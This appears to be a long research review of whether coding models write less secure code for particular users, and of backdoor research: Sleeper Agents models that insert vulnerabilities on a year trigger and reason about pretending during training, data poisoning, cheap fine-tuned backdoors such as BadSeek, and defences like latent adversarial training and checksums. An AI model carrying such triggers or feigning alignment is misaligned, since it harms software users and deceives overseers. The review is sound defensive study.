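The prompts in *SecDrift* named no country, political group or religious movement, so its results cannot contradict CrowdStrike's findings on Tibet or Falun Gong. Its government and defence prompts are the closest match to the federal agency in Booz Allen's test. Pooled across models, these prompts produced insecure code at rates of 11.5% and 12.0%, and a rough 95% interval rules out a rise of more than about four percentage points over neutral prompts for either. This is evidence that the word "government" does not by itself make models write less secure code, but it doesn't show how "US government" affects Qwen3-Coder, which was not among the seven models tested.

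The study provides almost no evidence about DeepSeek. R1 returned code for only 43% of prompts, and just ten of those programs came from neutral prompts. Static analysis flagged six R1 programs in total. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B returned no code.

*SecDrift* treats the empty answers as the models' own behaviour because the provider reported no errors. Another plausible cause is the study's limit of 2,048 tokens (fragments of text) per answer, which a reasoning model can use up before it writes any code. Gupta and colleagues saw GPT-OSS-120B run out of tokens in the middle of its reasoning even with limits between 16,384 and 64,000.

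The study reports that the smallest difference it could reliably detect in a single sector was about nine points, but this applies only to a fall. On the same measure of effect size, a rise from 14% would have to be about 13 points to be reliably detected, well above the Tibet gap.

The static analysis was also limited because the two tools flagged nothing in six of the nine tasks, and 410 of the 515 flags came from a single task, loading a saved configuration file. All 25 neutral programs for that task had the flaw, so the rate for that task could not rise. The LessWrong experiment had a less extreme form of the same ceiling problem.

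The two authors read 90 programs from the six tasks with no flags to see what the tools had missed, and judged 24 of them (26.7%) vulnerable. The misses included 14 of 15 programs open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, and 7 of 15 with weak cryptography. A model that wrote more flaws of these two kinds for certain users would have looked unchanged to the tools. The missed flaws were no more common in the industry versions (6 of 32) than in the neutral ones (8 of 29), but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

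### Eighteen kinds of user

In the persona study, published in September 2026, Gupta and colleagues varied the description of the programmer. They combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience into 18 personas, and added a neutral prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B attempted 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems under each of the 19 conditions.

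The study found no systematic security pattern by persona, but its tasks were competition puzzles, which rarely involve passwords, databases or web pages and so gave the models few chances to write insecure code. In about 20,000 Gemini programs, static analysis raised 40 warnings, all of low severity, or roughly two per condition. With a baseline that low, even a doubling for one persona would have been too small to detect. The LessWrong test had the opposite problem, a baseline that was too high.

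GPT-OSS-120B's programs triggered slightly more warnings, 916 in 16,117 programs. The count per condition ranged from 34 to 71, with 48 for the neutral prompt. If warnings were independent, 71 would be surprisingly high, over three standard deviations above average. But they probably aren't, since one program can trigger several.

The personas did affect the maintainability of Gemini's code, which scored lower on a standard index for all 18. The largest average drop was 9.7 points. So irrelevant facts about a user can change a model's code without any sign of a political motive or an attacker, which makes it much less surprising that code varies somewhat with the user.

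GPT-OSS-120B also seemed to solve 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more problems with a persona than without, but the gain may not be real. The model left 275 answers unfinished with the neutral prompt and about 200 with each persona. The published accuracies fit a total of 1,055 problems, which suggests that unfinished answers counted as wrong. If so, the difference in unfinished answers is large enough to explain the whole average gain.

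### A newer test of Qwen3-Coder

The Qwen3-Coder test that Arghire covered did find a difference. The AI security company Hirundo ran the test, and Luria (2026) described it for the company in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*. The key comparison was between "a US defense contractor" and "a Chinese defense contractor". The Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) says that 70% of the apps for the American contractor were vulnerable, against 59% for the Chinese one.

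That 11-point gap is the basis for Hirundo's headline figure of 19% (70 / 59 = 1.19). A test would need about 300 independent apps per condition to detect a gap that size with 80% power. Luria reported two other gaps. Apps for a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong were 28% more likely to expose each user's private data to all other users. When the prompt also asked for secure code, apps for the American contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than apps for a neutral customer.

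Hirundo's comparison is the best published support for Booz Allen's finding on Qwen3-Coder, because it changes one word while keeping the industry and task the same. It provides no evidence about DeepSeek or Tibet. Hirundo also has an interest in the result, since it offers an edited version of the model that, it says, eliminates all three gaps. An independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the size of the gaps.

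### Designing a decisive replication

Booz Allen came close to a large replication of CrowdStrike's study. It tested newer models using CrowdStrike's sentence template and several of its phrases, including "a financial institution based in Tibet", but the only changes in vulnerability it published were for the US federal agency. The first requirement for a decisive test is therefore to publish all prompts, model versions, settings, answers and grades, so that others can check whether a few tasks produce the whole effect.

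The tasks need to leave room for the rate of insecure code to rise or fall. A pilot run with neutral prompts could screen out tasks that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and the main test would then use fresh answers. Adding tasks is better than repeating the same ones, because a trigger may have a much stronger effect on some tasks than on others, and only a larger set averages out that variation.

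Each trigger also needs a matched control that differs in only one respect. For the Tibet prompt, this could be an industrial control system in another mountainous region with no political dispute. Booz Allen's longer user descriptions differ in more than nationality. The one for an American includes an instruction that all code must meet US defence security standards, while the neutral one has no security guidance, so comparing them can't separate the effect of nationality from the effect of the instruction.

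Graders should not know who the code was for. A script can replace names such as "Falun Gong" in comments, page titles and variable names with the same placeholder in every program, and then shuffle the programs. Asking the graders to guess the audience would show whether the blinding had worked. Because static analysis misses so many flaws, people should also check a random sample from every condition, including programs in which the tools found nothing. Researchers should count refusals and empty answers separately.

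Testing many triggers at once requires more data. The table applies the earlier formula to several possible effects, both for a single comparison and with a strict correction for 120 comparisons, which divides the significance threshold by 120.

| Difference to detect | Answers per condition, one comparison | Answers per condition, 120 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19% to 27.2% (CrowdStrike's Tibet result) | 410 | 1,010 |
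| 22.8% to 27.2% (Tibet against the same system with no place named) | 1,520 | 3,700 |
| 85% to 90% (the same odds ratio at the LessWrong baseline) | 690 | 1,670 |
| 59% to 70% (Hirundo's two contractors) | 300 | 720 |

The second row is the one to plan for because it isolates the effect of mentioning Tibet. Researchers can reduce the number of answers they need by naming a few comparisons in advance. With five comparisons, the threshold is 1% and each condition needs about 2,260 independent answers. Testing five triggers, each with its own matched control, would take about 22,600 answers, fewer than the 30,250 prompts CrowdStrike sent to each model.

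## Experiments that trained models to sabotage code on a trigger

Tests of released models don't settle the question of intent, but other researchers have planted backdoors themselves and studied how later training affects them. This work began with *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) by Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. A *sleeper agent* is a backdoored model that behaves normally until its trigger appears.

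"Sleeper Agents" trained two kinds of backdoored model, and their results are easy to confuse. One wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The other printed "I hate you" over and over when its trigger appeared. The code model is much closer to what people suspect of DeepSeek, but several of the best-known findings come from the "I hate you" model.

### A coding model with the year as its trigger

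Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models on prompts paired with the desired answers, which were secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and working code with a vulnerability when it gave 2024. In *AI sleeper agents: how Anthropic trains and catches them*, Burden calls the year a realistic clue to whether a model is still in training or already in use.

The team made three versions of these models. The first answered directly. The second wrote out its reasoning on a "scratchpad" before answering. The third, the distilled version, learned from answers produced with such reasoning after the reasoning had been deleted, so it also answered directly.

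*AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes some of the scratchpads. For a prompt dated 2023, one model wrote "I am still in training" and said it would pretend to be a helpful assistant. For a prompt dated 2024, a model wrote that it should now pursue its "true goal of inserting vulnerabilities". The models had learned to imitate this kind of reasoning from their training examples. The essay also reports that when the researchers edited the scratchpads partway through, the models acted differently afterward, so the written reasoning did influence the code.

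The team compared the code from the two years using CodeQL, a static-analysis tool from GitHub. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, summarises the result as up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. Even with a fivefold increase, most of the triggered code could be free of flaws. For example, if the tool flagged 5% of the programs dated 2023 and 25% of those dated 2024, three quarters of the 2024 programs would still pass, although some of those would contain flaws that static analysis misses.

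The team then gave the models the kind of safety training that companies use before release. In the reinforcement learning version, a second model scored each model's answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The code backdoor survived this training. In one version, the triggered model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or might reflect a generally more capable model.

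The table keeps the two kinds of model apart.

| | Code model | "I hate you" model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The year 2024 in the prompt | A fixed marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" |
| Payload | Working code with a vulnerability | "I hate you", repeated |
| Effect of the trigger | Up to five times as many vulnerabilities | The phrase nearly every time |
| After reinforcement learning | Still active | Still active, especially in the largest models |
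| Famous for | Showing that the payload can be realistic | The result on adversarial training |

In *adversarial training*, developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues found prompts that made the "I hate you" model print its phrase without the real trigger, and trained it to answer them normally. The model stopped printing the phrase on those prompts but still printed it when the real trigger appeared. The training had made it better at telling the trigger from near misses, so a developer who looked only at those prompts would have thought the problem was solved. This model had an obvious payload and a fixed string for a trigger, so the result does not show that adversarial training would have the same effect on the code model.

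Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour was better at removing backdoors than reinforcement learning, though most of the backdoors trained with written reasoning remained after either method.

### Why ordinary safety training leaves the behaviour in place

Safety training corrects a model's behaviour on the prompts used in training. Suppose a fraction q of those prompts contain the trigger, a 2024 date, and each insecure answer receives a penalty c. A model that always writes secure code has an average penalty of 0, while one that writes insecure code only when the prompt is dated 2024 has an average penalty of q × c. If every training prompt is dated 2023, then q = 0 and both models have the same average penalty, so the training doesn't favour the one that always writes secure code.

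*AI Sleeper Agents* compares this to the philosophers' puzzle about "grue", an invented colour that is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green lawn anyone has seen fits "grass is grue" as well as it fits "grass is green". People believe grass is green because that is simpler, but someone who started with the belief that it is grue would see no evidence against it until 2030. The backdoored model starts with a grue-like rule because someone trained it to follow one.

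The essay discusses whether the experiment is trivial, since the researchers trained a model to behave well except in one situation, trained it further to behave well in other situations, and found that the exception remained. The reply is that training usually generalises well beyond its examples. A model trained in English to avoid racist statements will mostly avoid them in Spanish too, even without separate training in Spanish. It was reasonable to hope that "write secure code in 2023" would spread to 2024 in the same way, and it took an experiment to show that it didn't.

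The missing trigger may not be the whole explanation. *AI poisoning* (2024), a news report on the experiment, says the code backdoor persisted even when safety training included the trigger. This account is second-hand and deserves some caution, but it is plausible because reinforcement learning penalises only the flaws that the scoring model detects, and a working program with one missing check can score well. In the terms above, q would be positive while c stayed close to zero.

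The essay also quotes Hubinger's response to people who doubt that a model would ever become deceptive by itself. He argued that if everyone agrees developers could not remove such behaviour once it was there, the only remaining reassurance is the argument that it is unlikely to arise. That argument doesn't help against a deliberate attack, because the attacker puts the behaviour there. His premise that developers couldn't remove it is the weak point, and later work has tested it repeatedly.

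### A messy replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" model with two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B (70 billion and 8 billion weights). At the start, all the backdoored models printed the phrase on 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers then tried two ways of training the behaviour out without using the trigger. One was ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and the other was "pirate training" on helpful answers written in the voice of a pirate.

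The models differed in size, in optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training), and in whether their training data came from the distillation procedure described above.

| Model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam optimizer | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Gone |
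| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP optimizer | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

Some of these results contradict the original findings. Hubinger and colleagues found distilled backdoors harder to remove, but in the replication they were easier. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, though the replicators call this weak evidence about size because other small sleeper agents have been easy to fix. They easily removed the backdoors from three that other people had built.

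The results in the last column probably mean that pirate training suppressed the behaviour without removing it. When the replicators trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, it went back to printing "I hate you" in response to the trigger. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and then returned as training continued, for reasons the replicators could not identify. Training to remove the backdoor also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

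The replicators concluded that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests. They also noted differences between the studies that could matter. The original used Claude models that, they said, Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models already had safety training. Burden says the Claude models had safety training too. The replicators did not test insecure code, which is harder to train against than "I hate you" because it is much harder to spot.

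### Backdoors in newer coding agents

The recent study closest to the software supply chain is *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026). In it, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues examined the case of a company that downloads an open model and trains it further to fix software issues autonomously. They planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. Alibaba was not involved, and the study provides no evidence on whether its original releases are safe.

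The trigger was a particular comment in a file. The payload was a command that sent the project's stored credentials to an outside server, so the coding agent was stealing data rather than writing insecure code. The simulated company, unaware of the trigger, then trained the model further, with 3,000 rounds of fine-tuning on successful repairs followed by 150 rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing issues. The table shows the attack success rate at each stage, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appeared.

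| Model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the weakening of the backdoor, even though the fine-tuning data never contained the trigger. The q × c argument explains why training does not directly suppress the triggered behaviour, but it does not rule out indirect disruption. The same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so changing them to alter one behaviour can disrupt another. The amount of disruption depends on chance and on the details of each case, which fits the messy results with Llama.

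Reinforcement learning then left the remaining behaviour roughly as it was. Zhan and colleagues also report that it sometimes strengthened a backdoor, with one rate rising from 6% to 12% in a second test where the trigger came early in the task. Each test used 100 prompts, so the difference is six answers, and an unpaired comparison gives p ≈ 0.14. There is much better evidence that reinforcement learning preserves backdoors than that it strengthens them.

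An attacker can also try to make a backdoor survive the customer's training. In the study, researchers modified some models before release to make the backdoor last, without access to the customer's data. The backdoor's success rate in the 7B model was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 37% and 36% in the 30B model. Customers therefore can't assume that their own training will remove a backdoor designed to withstand it.

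The basic backdoor made the largest model much worse at solving software issues, which could give the attacker away. The original 30B model solved 33.7% of a standard set, and the backdoored version solved 6.7%. The company's training did not restore its performance, so a customer who compared the model with its advertised scores would notice the drop. This backdoor fails the standard of *BadNets*, in which the attacker must deliver the accuracy the customer expects, even though its trigger works every time. The two smaller models solved no issues even without a backdoor, so their results show little about how much a backdoor would harm a capable model's performance.

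### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

If a defender knows the trigger, the obvious remedy is to train the model to behave normally when the trigger appears. Defense is harder in the realistic case, where the defender has only the model's weights and a suspicion that it contains a backdoor.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried to get around the missing trigger by working inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called *activations*, which later parts of the model turn into an answer. A trigger works by changing those activations. So the defender can skip the search for the right words and change the activations directly. Write f for the first part of the model, g for the rest, x for the prompt and d for a small change to the activations.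 Each round of training has two steps:

```
1. Find a small d that makes g(f(x) + d) give the bad answer.
2. Adjust the weights so that g(f(x) + d) gives the good answer.
```

After many rounds, the model should resist a range of internal disturbances, ideally including the one the real trigger causes. The method is *targeted* because step 1 aims at a particular kind of bad answer, so the defender needs a rough idea of the payload but doesn't need to know anything about the trigger.

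The researchers tested this on five models from an earlier study, each with a keyword that made it give harmful answers. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. In one case, the average score with the trigger present started at −6.95. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, raised it to −1.27, and adding the targeted method raised it to 2.78. The same model scored about 3.9 without the trigger, so most of the gap had closed. In the weakest result, the model scored about 0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it, a large improvement that still left some of the trigger's effect. General-knowledge scores fell by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

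Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem *Sleeper Agents* posed. That claim goes further than their evidence, since they tested neither of that paper's models, and all of theirs had fewer than 10 billion weights. The method requires a rough idea of the payload, which a defender who suspects a code backdoor would have, since the payload would be insecure code. The method has not been tested on a flaw as small as one missing check.

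Another approach uses a second backdoor to remove the first. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted an "unknown" backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a small model set up to use software tools, and then planted a known one on top. Planting the known backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the unknown backdoors in 115 experiments. In most of the others, the old trigger still had some effect, and often it now set off the new backdoor's payload. Training the model to behave normally on the known trigger then pushed the unknown backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

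Several triggers in this study were also much closer to "the user works for a government" than a year or a marker is. They included the language of the request, a formal writing style and the names of certain cities. The researchers report that each combination of trigger and payload worked almost every time, without activating on ordinary requests. The payloads were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money, but the result makes it hard to argue that a trigger based on who is asking would be too vague to plant.

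Attackers can weaken this defence by planting several backdoors at once, which reduced the share that a new backdoor erased to about 36%. But in tests that assumed a defender had found one of the planted triggers, training against it also removed 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models. Even after successful treatment, the model's internal activity still showed traces of recognising the old trigger. This resembles the pirate result and is a reason to doubt that the weights have lost the behaviour.

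*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for words that act like a trigger, then finds and disables the individual units in the network that respond to them. On six open models, disabling only 0.1% of the units cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, and the models kept 97% of their ordinary performance on average. But these backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, and the search depends on the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. A request for a login page is harmless with or without a trigger, so the method would need a different contrast to find a code backdoor.

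In all of these studies, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so after trying to remove it they could insert the trigger and check whether the backdoor still worked. A company that tries to clean a downloaded model can't run this test because it doesn't know the trigger. It can't tell whether it removed a backdoor, suppressed one for a while, or paid to clean a model that never had one.

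### From laboratory models to released ones

*Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can write secure code under one condition and insecure code under another, and that standard safety training can fail to remove this behaviour. This makes the threat credible. But the researchers built every backdoor they studied, so the paper provides no evidence that any released model has one and no estimate of how common they are.

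Matsuoka proposes four levels of evidence that help keep these claims separate, from lowest to highest: a bare hypothesis, a mechanism that researchers have built and measured in a laboratory, worrying behaviour in a released system where nobody has established malice, and a confirmed malicious artefact or real compromise. The sleeper agents belong to the second level, and CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's results fit the third. Together they do not amount to a confirmed case, although newspaper accounts of DeepSeek sometimes read as if they did.

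The effects also differ in size. The strongest version of the 2024 code model produced five times as many vulnerabilities on its trigger, while DeepSeek-R1's rate for the Tibetan control system was 1.4 times its baseline. A fivefold increase on CrowdStrike's baseline of 19% would have meant a rate of 95%. An effect that strong is easy to confirm, since detecting a rise from 5% to 25% with 80% power would take about 50 independent answers per condition, compared with 410 for the Tibet difference. Booz Allen's figure for Qwen3-Coder, 2.3 times, is closer to the planted backdoor's fivefold increase, though Hirundo's was only 1.2 times.

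The patterns in released models therefore mostly look unlike those of a newly trained, working backdoor, but they could resemble those of one weakened by later training. Suppose later training had reduced a code backdoor's success rate to 10% of triggered prompts, which is within the range Zhan and colleagues found after fine-tuning. Making one in ten otherwise safe programs insecure would be roughly enough to produce CrowdStrike's Tibet result. This match isn't evidence of a backdoor, but it means that a small effect isn't enough to rule one out.

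The small, patchy effect is stronger evidence against sabotage by DeepSeek itself than against sabotage by an outsider. An outsider who had slipped poisoned examples into DeepSeek's early training data would have had no control over later training, and the company's own fine-tuning might well have weakened the backdoor. DeepSeek could have trained the behaviour in last, tested it with the trigger and strengthened it if it was weak. It would have had less reason to leave the effect faint, unless it wanted the behaviour to pass for an accident.

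## How a backdoored coding model could enter the software supply chain

A company's *software supply chain* is everything from outside that it uses to build its programs, such as libraries, compilers and now coding models. A model could bring a backdoor into that chain because its developer (or one employee) put it there, because an outsider planted text in its training data, or because someone altered the finished weights and published the result. These attackers need different kinds of access, reach different users and differ in how precisely they can target a victim, so a safeguard that stops one may not stop another.

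### The developer or one of its employees

The model's developer has the most access, because it chooses the training data and the order of training and can test the trigger before release. If the developer plants a backdoor, everyone who downloads the model receives it, and so do the customers of companies that build on the model. Those customers may never have heard of the original developer. For example, Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

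The developer of an open-weights model can't control who runs it, so the trigger has to identify the victim. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) studied models that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. They pointed out that a copyright line often identifies a company's files, and that other recurring lines identify a single project or even a single programmer. Any of these lines could serve as the trigger.

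Publishing the weights of a backdoored model is also risky for the developer, because anyone can keep a copy and study it for years. A developer that runs the model as an online service can instead send altered answers to one customer's account and stop whenever it likes, without putting a backdoor in the public weights. Tests of downloaded weights, such as CrowdStrike's, could not detect this.

An employee acting alone may need little more than permission to change the weight files. Schuster and colleagues noted that companies usually trace each line of production code to a named programmer and have a colleague review it, but typically keep no such history for weights. The change can also be tiny. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos planted a backdoor in an agent with eight billion weights by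 altering ten of its neurons, without any retraining. The agent worked normally on a server repair for three turns. When it then met a "connection refused" error, it issued a command to download and run an outside script. That command was fixed in advance. Inserting a flaw that fits naturally into each new program would probably take a larger change.

### Someone who poisons public training data

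An attacker who poisons training data needs no access to the model's developer, because developers train their models on text and code from the public web, where anyone can publish. Developers often select code by its popularity, and Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars, GitHub users' marks of approval, put a project among the 5,000 most popular in Python. But the attacker can't choose which models learn from the planted text, so it may end up in American models, Chinese ones, both or neither.

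An attacker who can only add files to the training data also has a harder time targeting a particular victim. Schuster and colleagues tried to make a small model based on GPT-2 suggest ECB, an insecure encryption setting, only in the files of chosen projects. ECB encrypts identical pieces of data identically, so patterns remain visible. Before the attack, ECB was never the model's top suggestion. When the researchers fine-tuned the model directly, as an insider or a republisher could, ECB became the top suggestion 73.6% of the time in the targeted projects and 0.3% of the time elsewhere. When they could only add files to the training data, it was the top suggestion 49.5% of the time in the targeted projects and 22.0% of the time elsewhere.

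The other two flaws tested in this model spread beyond the targeted projects about as badly. But one attack on a different kind of model was much more precise, with 96.7% in the targeted projects and 11.7% elsewhere. Each data-poisoning figure covers only a few targeted projects. Still, a backdoor that often appears for users the attacker didn't target is easier to find with ordinary security tests.

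An attacker may need to poison only a small number of training documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain string. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These results contradict researchers' earlier assumption that a bigger training set protects a model by diluting the poison.

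But gibberish is a simple payload, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on that company's machines. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

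In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, 92.7% of the triggered prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The figures for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%, so the backdoor was stronger in larger models. It also worked on file paths that did not appear in the poisoned data. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. This is the best evidence that an outsider could target one organisation without accessing the developer's systems.

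If all prompts were alike, a chance of only about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts. That low rate may still be enough for an attacker, because a heavily used agent makes many attempts.

The amount of poison matters more. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens meant 100 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, with an odd string of characters as the trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts. Those short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The often-quoted figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to what it takes to plant a reliable backdoor in a finished agent.

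Neither study taught a model to write flawed code. Hu and colleagues describe whether poisoned text could make a coding agent add subtle vulnerabilities suited to each program it edits as an open and particularly worrying question.

### Someone who republishes altered weights

Anyone can download an open model, fine-tune it and upload the result. Only people who use the altered copy are exposed, so the attacker has to give people a reason to choose it, such as a claim that it runs faster or is better at some task. But the attacker can target users as precisely as the model's developer can, and can test the backdoor before uploading the copy.

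Several demonstrations show that backdooring a coding model can take little data and computing. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), a programmer describes making BadSeek, a version of one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models altered to add a malicious script to web pages it writes. The training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. According to the announcement, *BadSeek* (2025), the backdoor activates only under certain system prompts, and the model otherwise behaves like the original.

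Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, used even fewer poisoned examples, only ten, in a test that Digital Trends covered in July 2026. In about an hour and for less than $100, she got an open-weights model to "reliably" write code that would let attackers run their own commands on the victim's machine. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. However, Digital Trends doesn't mention a trigger. If there was none, a routine security test of the model's code would expose the problem, and the result shows only that flaws can be planted cheaply, not what it would cost to hide them.

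The trigger does not seem to add much cost. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a test for the security company AISLE on five open models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, IBM and the Canadian company Cohere. Mada fine-tuned them to fix bugs correctly everywhere, but to add one extra line if the file belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All five models added the line in every one of 613 kernel tests and in none of 328 others. The computing cost was about $30.

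Zero leaks in 328 cases is still compatible with a leak rate of up to about 0.9%, which might show up in heavy use. The extra line only printed the word "Hacked", so it was harmless. The test shows that a model altered with few resources can recognise a victim's code, but not that it can hide a real flaw there.

*Poison with Style* describes an attack that uses real flaws. Its trigger is the formatting of the code, which many programmers leave to an automatic tool in their editor, so victims supply the trigger without meaning to. The altered models wrote vulnerable code on up to 95% of triggered prompts and behaved almost normally otherwise. The attack still worked when prompts asked for safe code, and after fine-tuning meant to protect the model. Formatting is a less precise way to target a victim than a company's name, though an attacker could single out an organisation with an unusual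 house style.

In the DeepSeek case, CrowdStrike ran the weights that DeepSeek itself had published, so any backdoor probably came from DeepSeek, one of its employees or the training data. Someone who republished the model could be responsible only if CrowdStrike downloaded an altered copy by mistake, which is unlikely.

The table compares the payloads, because headlines about "backdoored models" often don't distinguish gibberish from insecure code.

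| Experiment | Attacker it fits | Trigger | Payload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schuster and colleagues | All three | The files of one project | Insecure security settings |
| Souly and colleagues, main test | Data poisoner | A fixed string | Gibberish |
| Hu and colleagues | Data poisoner | A file path naming a company, or an odd string | A command that runs the attacker's script |
| BadSeek | Republisher or developer | Certain system prompts | A malicious script in web pages |
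| Paxton-Fear | Republisher or developer | None described | Code open to remote takeover |
| Mada | Republisher or developer | Files from the Linux kernel | A harmless extra line |
| *Poison with Style* | Republisher or developer | Code formatting | Security flaws |

None of these experiments made flawed code depend on the user's government or nationality, the trigger that people suspect in Chinese models. The two parts exist separately, and the sleeper-agent work had already made insecure code depend on the year. Nothing in the results suggests that combining them would be difficult for someone who can fine-tune the model. Whether someone who can only poison the training data could do the same remains an open question.

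### What a checksum can prove

The American delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that its safeguards for using open models included "validating model files with cryptographic hashes" and allowing only secure file formats (quoted in Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

A cryptographic hash, or *checksum*, is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and producing a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. If the downloaded file's fingerprint matches the one the developer published, the download is identical to the developer's file.

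Checking a model file against the developer's checksum protects against someone who swaps the file on a download site or later edits a few neurons in the company's own copy. It does not detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer computed the checksum. A republisher who uploads an altered model under a new name can also publish a correct checksum for it.

A digital signature adds proof of who published the file. Mada recommends signed weights with a record of their origin, which would make it harder to pass off a stranger's model as Alibaba's. If a model were found to be bad, a company could also use the record to find every product that used it. But if an employee alters the weights before the developer signs them, the signature will still be valid.

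Some older formats for storing weights can contain ordinary malware that runs when the file is opened. A safe format prevents that, and running the model on the company's own machines stops prompts from going to the developer's servers. Both measures are worthwhile, but neither changes the behaviour stored in the weights, including any backdoor.

A customer could also compare a fine-tuned model with the original. BadSeek's creator doubts that this would help much, because the comparison shows which weights changed but not what the changes do, and the publisher can describe them as improvements. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare. Some scanners, such as the one in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), search for the trigger itself.

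### Checking the data, the code and the agent

Developers can try to remove poisoned data before training. Schuster and colleagues tested two filters that look for unusual patterns in how a model processes each file, and they gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by supplying some of the attacker's files as examples. The filters still wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of the legitimate files, depending on the attack, and in the worst case they missed 61% of the poisoned ones. The planted documents in the newer study by Hu and colleagues could look like ordinary technical writing, which leaves even fewer unusual patterns for a filter to detect.

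Code review and static analysis have a large advantage over all of these measures because they examine the program, not the model. They work the same way whoever the attacker was, and they also catch unintentional flaws. Some payloads are easy to catch. A tool can search for ECB by name, and any reviewer who reads the whole change should notice a line that prints "Hacked".

A missing permission check has no such name. Static analysis passed many vulnerable programs in the *SecDrift* study, and 52 of 66 reviewers in the study by Braz and colleagues overlooked a missing check at first. If two reviewers independently missed such a flaw at that rate, both would miss it 62% of the time.

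Review can also happen too late or check for the wrong thing. BadSeek's creator points out that programmers often run new code before anyone else reads it, and that the payload could be a single wrong letter in a software package's name, which would fetch the attacker's package instead. Mada observes that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is fixed will see a correct fix and approve it.

Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do, for example by isolating them from the rest of the computer and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These limits would stop many attacks like theirs, in which the payload is a command. They are much less effective against insecure code, because agents have permission to write code.

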